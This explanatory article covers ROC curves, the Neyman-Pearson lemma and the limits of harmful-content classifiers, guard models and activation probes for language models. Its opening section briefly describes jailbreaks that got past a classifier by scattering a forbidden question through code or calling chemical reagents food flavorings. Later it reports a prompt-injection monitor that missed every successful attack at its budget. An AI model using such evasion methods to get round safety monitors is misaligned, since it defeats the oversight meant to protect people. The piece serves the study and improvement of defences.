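# The Neyman-Pearson limit on misuse and harmful-content classifiers, and why their measured ROC curves can be non-concave

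## What does an ROC curve show about a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange for harm or misuse. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers, also called guard models or detectors, as a second line of defence in case the main model's training to refuse harmful requests fails. Every safety classifier lets some harm through and blocks some people who meant no harm. Its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between these two kinds of mistake. A theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson limits how good that curve can get.

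### What the classifiers screen

In the simplest setup, a classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers, and perhaps the answer afterwards. Attackers can get around both checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards, that defeated an earlier system at Anthropic. Some scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code, so the prompt looked harmless. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, so the answer looked harmless when read alone. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. Some models also write out their reasoning before they respond, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores the guards on that text too.

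Other classifiers, called probes, are small models that take a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers the language model computes as it processes a prompt. Since it has to compute them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models.

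A safety classifier gives each item a single numerical score, and a higher score means the item is more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. A flag may lead to a refusal, a second check by a larger classifier, or human review.

### Two rates and a curve

Two rates describe a classifier at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items it flags. Harmful items it does not flag are misses. (Other fields call the FPR the "false alarm rate" and the TPR the "hit rate", "recall" or "sensitivity".) *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, has an example of each error. One moderator flags a harmless personal disclosure, and another fails to flag a statement that excludes a group of people but contains no slur.

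A single pair of false-positive and true-positive rates is hard to judge. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models did, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. These guards may be poor at telling harmful items from benign ones, or they may tell them apart well enough but have thresholds that are too high. Lowering the threshold would catch more harm, but it can also block more harmless requests, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out for probes. To find out which explanation is right, one has to move the threshold through its whole range and record both rates at each setting. The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis.

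Ten invented items, five harmful and five benign, are enough to draw an ROC curve. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, and each row gives the true-positive and false-positive rates when the threshold is just below that item's score.

| Score | Item | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0% | 40% |
| 0.80 | benign | 20% | 40% |
| 0.70 | benign | 40% | 40% |
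| 0.65 | harmful | 40% | 60% |
| 0.55 | harmful | 40% | 80% |
| 0.40 | benign | 60% | 80% |
| 0.30 | harmful | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | benign | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | benign | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold drops, each harmful item moves the curve up a step and each benign item moves it a step to the right. The curve climbs to a TPR of 40%, runs flat until the FPR is also 40%, then climbs to a TPR of 80%. It moves one more step right, climbs to the top, and runs along the top edge to the right corner, where the classifier flags everything.

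A perfect classifier's ROC curve would go straight up the left edge and then straight across the top. Scores unrelated to harm would give, on average, the diagonal, because flagging 78% of all items at random catches about 78% of the harmful ones. Real detectors can come close to the diagonal. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, reports that its pattern-matching detector catches 86% of the bad behaviour with a false positive rate of 78%.

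People often boil the curve down to one number, the area under it, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it like this, with S⁺ for the score of a harmful item and S⁻ for the score of a benign one:

AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

The ten items make 25 pairs, each with one harmful and one benign item. The harmful item has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.72. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, suggest calling a value between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong" and one between 0.95 and 0.99 "very strong".

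The shape of the curve matters as well as its area. A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. The curve of the ten items is not concave, since it runs flat between an FPR of 0% and 40% and then climbs again. A non-concave stretch is a part of the curve that lies below a straight line joining two of its points. Here, the line from the start of the flat part (0%, 40%) to the top of the next climb (40%, 80%) passes above the curve. Gneiting and Vogel note that machine-learning papers usually call a concave curve "convex", while papers in psychology and medicine call it "proper". With ten items, a non-concave stretch means very little, because curves drawn from samples are typically a bit jagged. The interesting stretches are those that remain when the sample is large.

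### Why the far left matters most

The ROC curve doesn't show how common harm is, which matters greatly to anyone running the classifier. The FPR is calculated only from benign items and the TPR only from harmful ones, so the curve stays the same whether one message in two is harmful or one in a million.

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is harmful and that a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, which looks excellent on an ROC plot. Out of a million messages, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign messages, which is 9,999. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 flagged messages are harmful.

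The share of flagged items that really are harmful goes by the name of precision. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the general formula, which in terms of the share p of all items that are harmful comes to:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When p is tiny, precision depends mainly on the FPR. Raising the TPR in the example from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1%. To make half of the flags correct at a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 9 in every 100,000 benign messages.

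Much higher figures for the share of correct alerts usually come from much higher rates of harm. *StepShield* reports that about 60% of its best detector's alerts are correct. That detector has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, and 8.1% of the cases in the test set are rogue. If only 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, about 0.17% of the alerts would be correct at the same TPR and FPR.

This is why operators set a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept, and then look for the best TPR within it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% because benign prompts dominate realistic traffic and even modest FPRs may make a safeguard unusable. For traffic as clean as in the example, even 1% is a loose budget. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its FPR on that traffic was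 at most about 0.05%.

Some false alarms matter more than others when developers choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. They give false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks less than half the weight of a miss. The developers therefore accept that a student who asks how a famous data breach worked will be wrongly flagged more often than someone asking for a recipe.

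The acceptable FPR per check is even lower for AI agents, because an agent may take many steps on one task and a classifier that checks each step could raise a false alarm at any of them. Gao calculates that an FPR of 5% per check becomes 40% per task after ten checks, if the checks are independent. Checks on the same task are probably correlated, which would lower the per-task rate, though never below the 5% of a single check.

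If a deployment is limited to a 1% false-positive rate, it can use only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot's horizontal axis, so the rest of the curve has no bearing on it.

### Why the AUC can mislead

The AUC is the average height of the curve over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so it mostly reflects performance at FPRs above 1%. Performance at FPRs below 1% can add at most 0.01 to it. A classifier that caught nothing until its FPR reached 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUC of 0.99 but be useless under any stricter FPR limit. Hardt and Recht make the same point with two curves that have equal AUC but reach TPRs of 80% and 50% at an FPR of 10%.

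Real classifiers do this too. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran four publicly available safety classifiers on the same harmful and benign prompts:

| Classifier | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

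ShieldGemma's AUC is "strong" by Gneiting and Vogel's labels, but at a 1% false-positive budget it misses about 70% of the harmful prompts. The classifiers rank in the same order in both columns here. The test was fairly easy, with single English prompts and no adversarial rewriting, so the top rows probably overstate how well WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 perform.

On harder material, the detector with the highest AUC may not be the one that catches the most attacks at a fixed budget. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreaks. On Meta's Llama-3 model, a detector called MTK had the highest average AUC, 0.962, and caught 17.4% of the attacks at a 1% budget. A plain linear probe had a lower AUC, 0.938, but caught 41.6%, the best result of any internal detector on any of the four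 models in the study.

A classifier can do far worse on a single attack family than it does on average. For one family, which appends a crafted string to a harmful request, MTK on the older Llama-2 model had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a 5% false-positive budget. Most of these prompts scored higher than most benign prompts, which is enough for a high AUC, but most still scored below the threshold, which is set so that only the highest-scoring 5% of benign prompts exceed it.

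The most extreme case comes from Gao, who monitored an AI agent exposed to prompt injection, which is when an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Although the monitor had an AUC of 0.922, at a threshold set for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and so labels the test as having insufficient support. The two figures also measure different things, since the AUC compares single attempts by the agent while the budget applies to groups of ten attempts at the same task.

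The AUC is still a reasonable first check on whether a score carries any information about harm. For choosing a classifier to deploy, the TPR at the intended false-positive budget is more useful, and the curve near that budget is better still.

### What a measured curve leaves open

A measured ROC curve depends on the test items, so a very good curve may reflect an accident of the test data. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the prompts in one popular harmful set all end with a full stop, while most of those in a popular benign set do not. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark reached an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before running the tests above.

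A poor curve also doesn't show whether a better classifier is possible. ShieldGemma's 30.4% at a 1% budget can be improved on, because WildGuard reached 99.6% on the same prompts. But suppose the best classifier anyone has built for some kind of misuse catches 60% at the budget. Better training might raise that to 90%, or no classifier might be able to reach 90%. *The Entanglement Wall* gives the example of malware, where similar language can describe deploying it or analysing it during an authorised incident response. If an attacker and a defender send the same words, no classifier that sees only those words can flag one and pass the other, whatever its size or training data.

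For any given evidence there is a best possible curve, which may fall well short of the top left corner. Hardt and Recht reserve the name "ROC curve" for this one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, it is the curve of a test that thresholds the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an item is among harmful traffic than among benign traffic. A measured curve shows how well one classifier performs but doesn't show where the best possible curve lies.

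## Why can no classifier beat the likelihood-ratio test?

The best possible ROC curve depends only on how common each type of message is in benign traffic and in harmful traffic. Suppose, for example, that a classifier can distinguish only four types of message. Type A is everyday requests, type B is general questions about dangerous subjects, type C is requests for detailed instructions on those subjects, and type D is disguised requests for the same instructions, such as requests in encoded text.

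| Type | Share of benign messages | Share of harmful messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| B | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| C | 1.5% | 20% | 13.3 |
| D | 0.5% | 40% | 80 |

A message type's likelihood ratio is its share of harmful messages divided by its share of benign messages. Flagging every type D message adds 40 percentage points to the TPR and 0.5 points to the FPR, a ratio of 80. The ratio is 13.3 for type C, 3.75 for B and 0.11 for A. An operator with a limited false-positive budget should therefore flag D first, then C, B and A. The resulting ROC curve passes through (0.5%, 40%), (2%, 60%), (10%, 90%) and (100%, 100%). With straight lines between these points, its AUC is 0.9235.

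Flagging the types in any other order wastes some of the FPR budget. An operator who flags only type B catches 30% of the harm at an FPR of 8%. Flagging all of D, all of C and three-quarters of B would catch 82.5% at the same FPR.

A likelihood-ratio test flags items from the highest likelihood ratio downwards. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test can beat it, whatever the two distributions are.

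### The lemma and its proof

Before the lemma, statisticians often chose their tests by what Neyman and Pearson called "a happy intuition". In their 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the two looked for a general way to find the best test. They wanted rules of behaviour that would seldom lead to mistakes over many cases, and did not hope to learn whether any single hypothesis was true. A classifier's threshold is a rule of this kind. It controls how often the system errs, but can't settle whether a particular message is harmful.

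Take two fixed distributions, one for benign items and one for harmful items, and write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the probability of item x under each. The likelihood ratio of the item is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

The test has a threshold c. It flags x if L(x) is above c and passes x if L(x) is below c. If L(x) equals c, it flags x with some fixed probability. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with an equal or lower FPR has a higher TPR. This applies to every classifier, whatever its size or training, and to human reviewers, as long as they base their decisions on x alone.

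Neyman and Pearson's proof compares the likelihood-ratio test with a rival that has the same FPR but flags different items. Because the FPRs are equal, the items that only the likelihood-ratio test flags make up the same share of benign traffic as the items that only the rival flags. But each item in the first group is at least c times as probable in harmful traffic as in benign traffic, where c is the test's threshold, and each item in the second is at most c times as probable. So the first group makes up at least as large a share of harmful traffic as the second.

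Mao (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that also covers rivals with a lower FPR and rivals that make some decisions at random. Let T(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test flags x, and R(x) the probability that the rival does. Then for every item

(T(x) − R(x)) × (p₁(x) − c × p₀(x)) ≥ 0

If L(x) is above c, the second bracket is positive and T(x) is 1, so the first bracket can't be negative. If L(x) is below c, the second bracket is negative and T(x) is 0, so the first can't be positive. If L(x) equals c, the second bracket is zero.

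Now add up this product over all items, or integrate it if x is a continuous measurement. The sum of T(x) × p₁(x) is the TPR of the likelihood-ratio test, the sum of T(x) × p₀(x) is its FPR, and the same goes for the rival. The result is

TPR(T) − TPR(R) ≥ c × (FPR(T) − FPR(R))

The rival's FPR is no higher than the likelihood-ratio test's, and c is positive, so the right-hand side is at least zero. The rival's TPR therefore can't be higher than the likelihood-ratio test's, which proves the lemma. If the rival's FPR is lower, its TPR is also lower, by at least c times the difference in FPR.

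The ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio test is the Neyman-Pearson ceiling. Another test can reach it only by making practically the same decisions. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its version of the lemma, stating that any test that is best for a given budget must agree with the likelihood-ratio test on every item whose ratio is not exactly c, except perhaps on items that have no chance of occurring.

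Engineers took up the idea during the Second World War to interpret noisy radar signals. Hardt and Recht recount that this work led to the principle that a radar receiver should output a likelihood ratio, which is then compared with a threshold to make the decision. The "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" is a radar receiver.

### Budgets that fall between two types

The test flags at random when L(x) equals c because the budget may be enough to flag only some messages of a type. With a budget of 1% in the four-type example, the operator can flag all of type D, which uses 0.5%. Flagging all of type C would use another 1.5%, but only 0.5% is left. The test therefore flags each type C message with probability one third, which brings the FPR to exactly 1% and the TPR to 46.7%. Without the random choice, the best test within the budget flags only type D and catches 40%.

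If the likelihood ratio takes only a few values, an ROC curve without randomisation is a few separate points. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, show that randomising at ties fills in the straight lines between them. Efendi and colleagues describe the same procedure as a random choice between two non-randomised tests. In the example, two-thirds of the time the operator would use the test that flags only D, and one-third of the time the test that flags both C and D.

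An operator may well not want a random draw to decide which of two identical messages is refused and which is answered. A test that never randomises performs almost as well if no single value of the ratio covers much of the traffic. Mao notes that for continuous data, exact ties usually have probability zero, so the test needs no randomisation.

### Why the ceiling is concave

If the operator lowers the threshold from c to slightly below it, the newly flagged items all have ratios very close to c, so they are about c times as common in harmful traffic as in benign traffic. The TPR therefore rises about c times as much as the FPR, so the slope of the ceiling at any point equals the likelihood-ratio threshold there. The slope falls as the threshold falls, which makes the ceiling concave. In the four-type example, the slopes of the four segments are 80, 13.3, 3.75 and 0.11.

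Sacchetto and Gasparini work through a medical case with the same structure. Readers graded radiological scans of 109 patients, 51 of whom had the disease, on a five-step scale. The top grade went to 33 of the 51 diseased patients and 2 of the 58 healthy ones. The likelihood ratio for that grade is therefore 18.8, which is also the slope of the ROC curve's first segment. The next grade has a ratio of 1.14. The two below it both have a ratio of 0.38, so they form a single segment, and the bottom grade has a ratio of 0.10.

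Hardt and Recht also prove concavity without using slopes. Given any two tests, one can toss a biased coin to decide which to use. Varying the coin's bias lets this mixture reach any point on the straight line between the two tests' points on the ROC plot. The likelihood-ratio test does at least as well as the mixture, so the ceiling can't dip below the line. The ceiling also can't fall below the diagonal, because the likelihood-ratio test does at least as well as flagging items at random.

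These results don't require well-behaved distributions. Sacchetto and Gasparini point out that a test that thresholds the likelihood ratio itself has a concave ROC curve for any kind of data, correcting the applied literature, which often treats concavity as a special property of scores that rise steadily with the ratio. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) notes that the curves of other tests are not guaranteed to be concave.

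The ceiling is furthest above the diagonal where its slope passes from above 1 to below 1. In the four-type example, this point is (10%, 90%), and the gap is 80 percentage points. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) recovers the well-known result that this largest gap equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each type's benign and harmful shares, which comes to 0.8 in the example. So for any test based only on these types, the FPR and the share of missed harm add up to at least 20%.

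The slope also indicates whether a larger budget is worth having. Hardt and Recht show that if an operator can put a cost on each kind of error, the cheapest test is again a likelihood-ratio test. If correct decisions cost nothing and a share p of all items is harmful, its threshold is

c = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful. Flagging type D is then worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm. For type C the figure is 750, and for type B about 2,700. How much worse a miss is can't be derived mathematically. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, where the answer depends on whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. They left that judgment to whoever uses the test.

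### A perfect probability of harm reaches the ceiling

Few classifiers compute a likelihood ratio explicitly. Many put out something meant as a probability of harm, and an exact probability would do just as well. By Bayes' rule, if a share p of all items is harmful, the probability that item x is harmful is

Pr(harmful | x) = p × L(x) / (p × L(x) + 1 − p)

For any fixed p, this probability rises whenever L(x) rises. Ranking items by their probability of harm therefore puts them in the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. The order stays the same if p changes, although the probabilities themselves can change enormously:

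| Type | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm if half of all messages are harmful | Probability of harm if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80 | 98.8% | 0.79% |
| C | 13.3 | 93.0% | 0.13% |
| B | 3.75 | 78.9% | 0.037% |
| A | 0.11 | 10.0% | 0.0011% |

Developers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful messages than real traffic. A classifier that learned the third column perfectly would give type D messages a score of 98.8%, although fewer than 1 in 100 of them are harmful in sparse traffic. That score would be badly wrong for real traffic, but the classifier would still reach the ceiling at every false-positive budget, provided that the mix of messages within each class is the same as in training. The operator only has to set the threshold by the budget. An operator who instead flagged only messages that are more likely harmful than not would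 flag nothing in the sparse traffic.

More generally, the scores can be on any scale. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2026) state in *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* that a classifier is optimal at every FPR if and only if its score is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. The ratio, its logarithm and the probability of harm all meet this condition and have the same ROC curve.

They also note that training a classifier with a suitable loss function, such as binary cross-entropy, which penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong, amounts to approximating such a score. This is some reason to expect ordinary training to move a classifier towards the ceiling. It doesn't establish how close the classifier gets, because the result holds for a perfect fit and real classifiers learn from limited data. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic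 Variants* applies the same condition to predictions of disease risk, taking the ROC curve of a predicted probability to be optimal only if the model behind it is correctly specified.

A calibrated score can still fall below the ceiling. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items that score 0.3 are harmful. A classifier that gave every item the same score, equal to the overall share of harmful items, would be perfectly calibrated, but its ROC curve would be the diagonal. A calibrated score reaches the ceiling only if it is the probability of harm given all the information about the item that is available to the test.

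Medical statisticians use the link to combine several tests into one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a lung cancer trial in which patients had both an MRI and a CT scan. The method fits a model that estimates the probability of disease from both scan scores, then draws the ROC curve of that probability. The same method could combine the scores of two guard models. If the fitted probability were exact, no other way of combining the two scores could do better.

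### Two bell curves

In one standard case the whole ceiling follows from a single number. Suppose the evidence about each item is one measurement, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among benign items and another normal distribution with the same spread among harmful items. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With the benign average at zero, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

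log L(x) = d × x − d²/2

This rises steadily with x, so thresholding the measurement is the same as thresholding the ratio. If the threshold is t, the FPR is the share of the benign curve above t, and the TPR is the share of the harmful curve above t. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, these are Φ(−t) and Φ(d − t). Eliminating t gives the ceiling:

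TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

Gneiting and Vogel give the AUC for a more general version of this model, and their formula reduces to Φ(d/√2) when the spreads are equal. The table lists the values for two distances, with the four-type example for comparison.

| Distributions | AUC | Best TPR at 5% FPR | Best TPR at 1% FPR | Best TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, d = 2 | 0.9214 | 63.9% | 37.2% | 13.8% |
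| Bell curves, d = 3 | 0.9831 | 91.2% | 75.0% | 46.4% |
| Four types | 0.9235 | 71.3% | 46.7% | 8.0% |

These are the best results any test can achieve on this evidence. With d = 2, even the best possible classifier misses nearly 63% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Catching 90% at an FPR of 0.1% would require a distance d of about 4.4 standard deviations.

The four-type ceiling and the d = 2 ceiling have almost the same area under them, but they cross. The four types allow more detection at an FPR of 5% or 1%, and the bell curves allow more at 0.1%. This is because the likelihood ratio for the four types never exceeds 80, which limits detection at 0.1% to 8% of the harm. The ratio for the bell curves has no upper limit, and a few extreme items are very strong evidence of harm.

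The same calculation works when each item is a long list of numbers. Mao works it out for two normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction. The likelihood-ratio test then multiplies each number by the difference between the two class averages, adds up the results, and applies a threshold to the sum. A linear probe has the same form, since it computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations. If activations followed this pattern, no classifier could beat a linear probe with the right weights, and d would be the distance between the two average activations. If the two classes have different spreads, the best test also needs squared terms, as Sacchetto and Gasparini explain, and a linear test performs worse.

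### What the lemma takes for granted

The lemma applies when both distributions are completely specified. Neyman and Pearson called such hypotheses "simple", and one of their examples shows what can happen otherwise. It tests whether the mean of a normal population has moved from a known value. The best test flags high readings if the mean can only have risen and low readings if it can only have fallen, so no single test is best when both are possible. The same problem arises with harmful traffic when its make-up is unknown or changes, because each mix of attacks has its own likelihood ratio and its own best achievable ROC curve.

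Nobody can write down the two distributions for real messages. Hardt and Recht point out that describing the probability of every possible cat image looks no easier than recognising a cat. A classifier doesn't need the exact probabilities, only the order in which the likelihood ratio ranks messages, but it still needs some way to find that order.

The lemma also doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. Mullhaupt and Peng show how to construct a pair of distributions that produces any given ceiling, from a concave curve close to the diagonal to one close to the top left corner. The ceiling for a particular kind of misuse depends on the traffic, so finding it requires data.

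Finally, the ceiling depends on the evidence available to the test. Suppose a cruder classifier can't tell type C from type D. The merged type makes up 2% of benign messages and 60% of harmful ones, so its likelihood ratio is 30. At an FPR of 0.5%, the best possible TPR drops from 40% to 15%, while the AUC drops only from 0.9235 to 0.921. If the classifier instead can't tell type A from type B, the AUC falls to 0.7925, but the ceiling is unchanged at every FPR up to 2%. Whether a loss of evidence matters therefore depends on the FPR at which the operator runs the classifier.

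Discarding evidence cannot raise the best achievable detection rate at a given FPR, because any test that uses only part of the evidence is also a test on the full evidence, and the lemma already covers it. Neyman and Pearson calculated the loss from discarding evidence when five readings are used to detect that the standard deviation of a normal population with a known mean has doubled. At an FPR of 1%, the best test measures how far the readings lie from the known mean, and it misses 42% of real changes. A test based on the usual sample variance ignores the known mean and measures how far the readings lie from their own average, and it misses 49%.

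The ceiling for a classifier that reads both a prompt and its answer is therefore at least as high as the ceiling for one that reads only the prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads both, can in principle catch attacks that no prompt classifier could separate from innocent requests. A probe reads activations that a language model computes from the text. These activations can't contain more evidence of harm than the text does, so a probe's ceiling is no higher than that of a classifier that reads the same text. A probe may still come closer to that ceiling in practice, because the language model has already interpreted much of the message.

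## What does a non-concave curve say about a score?

A deployed safety classifier thresholds its score, not the likelihood ratio. The two tests agree at every false-positive budget only if the score ranks items in the same order as the ratio, which training doesn't guarantee. The shape of the ROC curve is a partial check on this. If the true curve has a non-concave stretch, the score ranks some items in the wrong order.

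Operators have a practical reason to threshold scores instead of estimated likelihood ratios. Medlock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* that a probability distribution is hard to estimate from data, and the ratio of two is harder still, because a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the ratio. For a safety classifier, the denominator is the share of benign traffic that looks like the item being scored. That share is tiny for the most suspicious items, so the estimated ratio is least reliable where a strict false-positive limit puts the threshold.

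### Concavity and the order of the scores

Suppose a classifier gives the highest score of the four earlier message types to type B, the general questions about dangerous subjects. Type D, the disguised requests, comes next, then type C, the open requests for instructions, and finally type A, the everyday requests. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below each type's score.

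| Type, from highest score to lowest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm if half of all messages are harmful | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.75 | 78.9% | 8% | 30% |
| D | 80 | 98.8% | 8.5% | 70% |
| C | 13.3 | 93.0% | 10% | 90% |
| A | 0.11 | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |

The four segments of this curve have slopes of 3.75, 80, 13.3 and 0.11. The curve is not concave because the slope rises from the first segment to the second. Its AUC is 0.8815, not much lower than the 0.9235 of the correct order. But at a budget of 2%, the operator can flag a quarter of the type B messages and nothing else, which catches 7.5% of the harm, compared with a ceiling of 60% at that budget.

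Gneiting and Vogel proved that this link between slope and order is exact. Three conditions are equivalent:

- the ROC curve is concave;
- the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises;
- the probability of harm never falls as the score rises.

As on the ceiling, the slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the newly flagged items, which here are the items that score s:

L(s) = (share of harmful items that score s) / (share of benign items that score s)

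Scores decrease from left to right along the curve, so the slope never increases in that direction exactly when L(s) never decreases as s increases. The third condition is equivalent to the second because a higher L(s) means a higher probability of harm, however common harm is.

The proof covers scores with smooth distributions and discrete scores. Every ROC curve measured on a finite sample falls under the discrete case, and the conditions there describe the sample, not the traffic it was drawn from.

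Gneiting and Vogel quote medical statisticians who call it "irrational", and in medical decisions "unethical", to threshold a score directly if its curve is not concave. That seems harsh for small dips. If benign and harmful scores are both normally distributed, the curve has a dip whenever their spreads differ. Suppose benign scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The likelihood ratio climbs to about 29 at a score of 2.67 and then falls, because benign scores spread more widely and eventually become more common than harmful ones. The non-concave stretch covers only FPRs below about 0.8%, so it would be invisible on a full-size plot. At an FPR of 0.1%, an ordinary threshold catches 1.5% of the harmful content, and the best test on the same score catches 2.9%. An operator who allows an FPR of 5% could ignore this dip.

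### A concave curve may still be a poor one

Conversely, Medlock and colleagues proved that if thresholding a score produces a concave curve, no other test on that score can do better. By the equivalence, a higher score on a concave curve never means a lower ratio L(s), so thresholding the score also thresholds L(s), and the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies.

The lemma applies here only to tests that use the score alone. L(s) combines all the messages that score s, and these may differ greatly in how strongly their text indicates harm. Suppose a second classifier gives types B, C and D the same high score and type A a low one. Its curve runs in a straight line from the origin to (10%, 90%), then in another to the top right corner. This curve is concave and has an AUC of 0.90, but its TPR is only 18% at an FPR of 2%, compared with 60% for a test that distinguishes all four types. A random score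 also has a concave curve, the diagonal.

A concave curve is therefore no evidence that a classifier is near the ceiling for the full text. If the dip in a non-concave curve is real, it proves that the classifier is below the ceiling and that a better test can be built from the scores it already produces. There are three ways to build one.

### Tossing a coin between two thresholds

The simplest way to repair a non-concave curve is to keep the classifier and randomise the threshold. Provost and Fawcett showed in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that this can reach any point on the hull, the lowest concave curve lying on or above the measured one. The operator finds the hull's corners on either side of the false-positive limit and tosses a weighted coin for each message to choose between their two thresholds.

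In the misordered example, the hull runs straight from (0%, 0%) to (10%, 90%), passing above the points (8%, 30%) and (8.5%, 70%). To meet an FPR budget of 2%, we apply the threshold that flags types B, C and D to a random one in five messages and let the rest through unchecked. The FPR is then a fifth of 10%, or 2%, and the TPR is a fifth of 90%, or 18%.

That is more than double the original 7.5%, but the test is an odd safeguard because it lets through four in five of the disguised requests, which are its strongest evidence of harm. A blocked sender can also try again.

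In return, the coin toss needs little data. Any labelled test set can supply the two rates at each of the two thresholds, and in this example one threshold flags nothing, so its rates are known exactly. The coin toss can also mix two different classifiers. Provost and Fawcett draw the hull over the curves of all available classifiers at once, and a classifier that contributes no point to the hull is not needed at any budget.

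Some statisticians think people should compare predictors by their hulls rather than their raw curves. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work on weather forecasts, argue in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* that an ROC curve is meant to measure the information in a forecast, and that the hull is the best curve available from it by random mixing. They call one forecast better than another only if its hull is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. Using hulls instead of raw curves can change a ranking. At a 2% budget, a guard that catches 12% of harm beats the misordered classifier on raw curves, where that classifier catches 7.5%, but loses to it on hulls, where it catches 18%. Comparing safety classifiers by their hulls is fair only if the operator would really randomize decisions. An operator who wants the same message to get the same answer every time should compare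 the raw curves.

A hull drawn from a sample also overstates the classifier's performance. The first ROC curve, from ten invented items, had an AUC of 0.72, but its hull has an area of 0.82. The hull never lies below the curve, so it removes every dip, including those caused only by chance. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) show in *Threshold Choice Methods* that the hull corresponds to the loss of someone who always picks the best threshold for the conditions, and call this bound "optimistic (but also unrealistic)".

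### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression turns scores into probabilities of harm. It uses a set of labelled items, called a calibration set, to fit a probability to each score, under the rule that the probability never falls as the score rises. The standard algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, merges neighbouring scores wherever the data break this rule.

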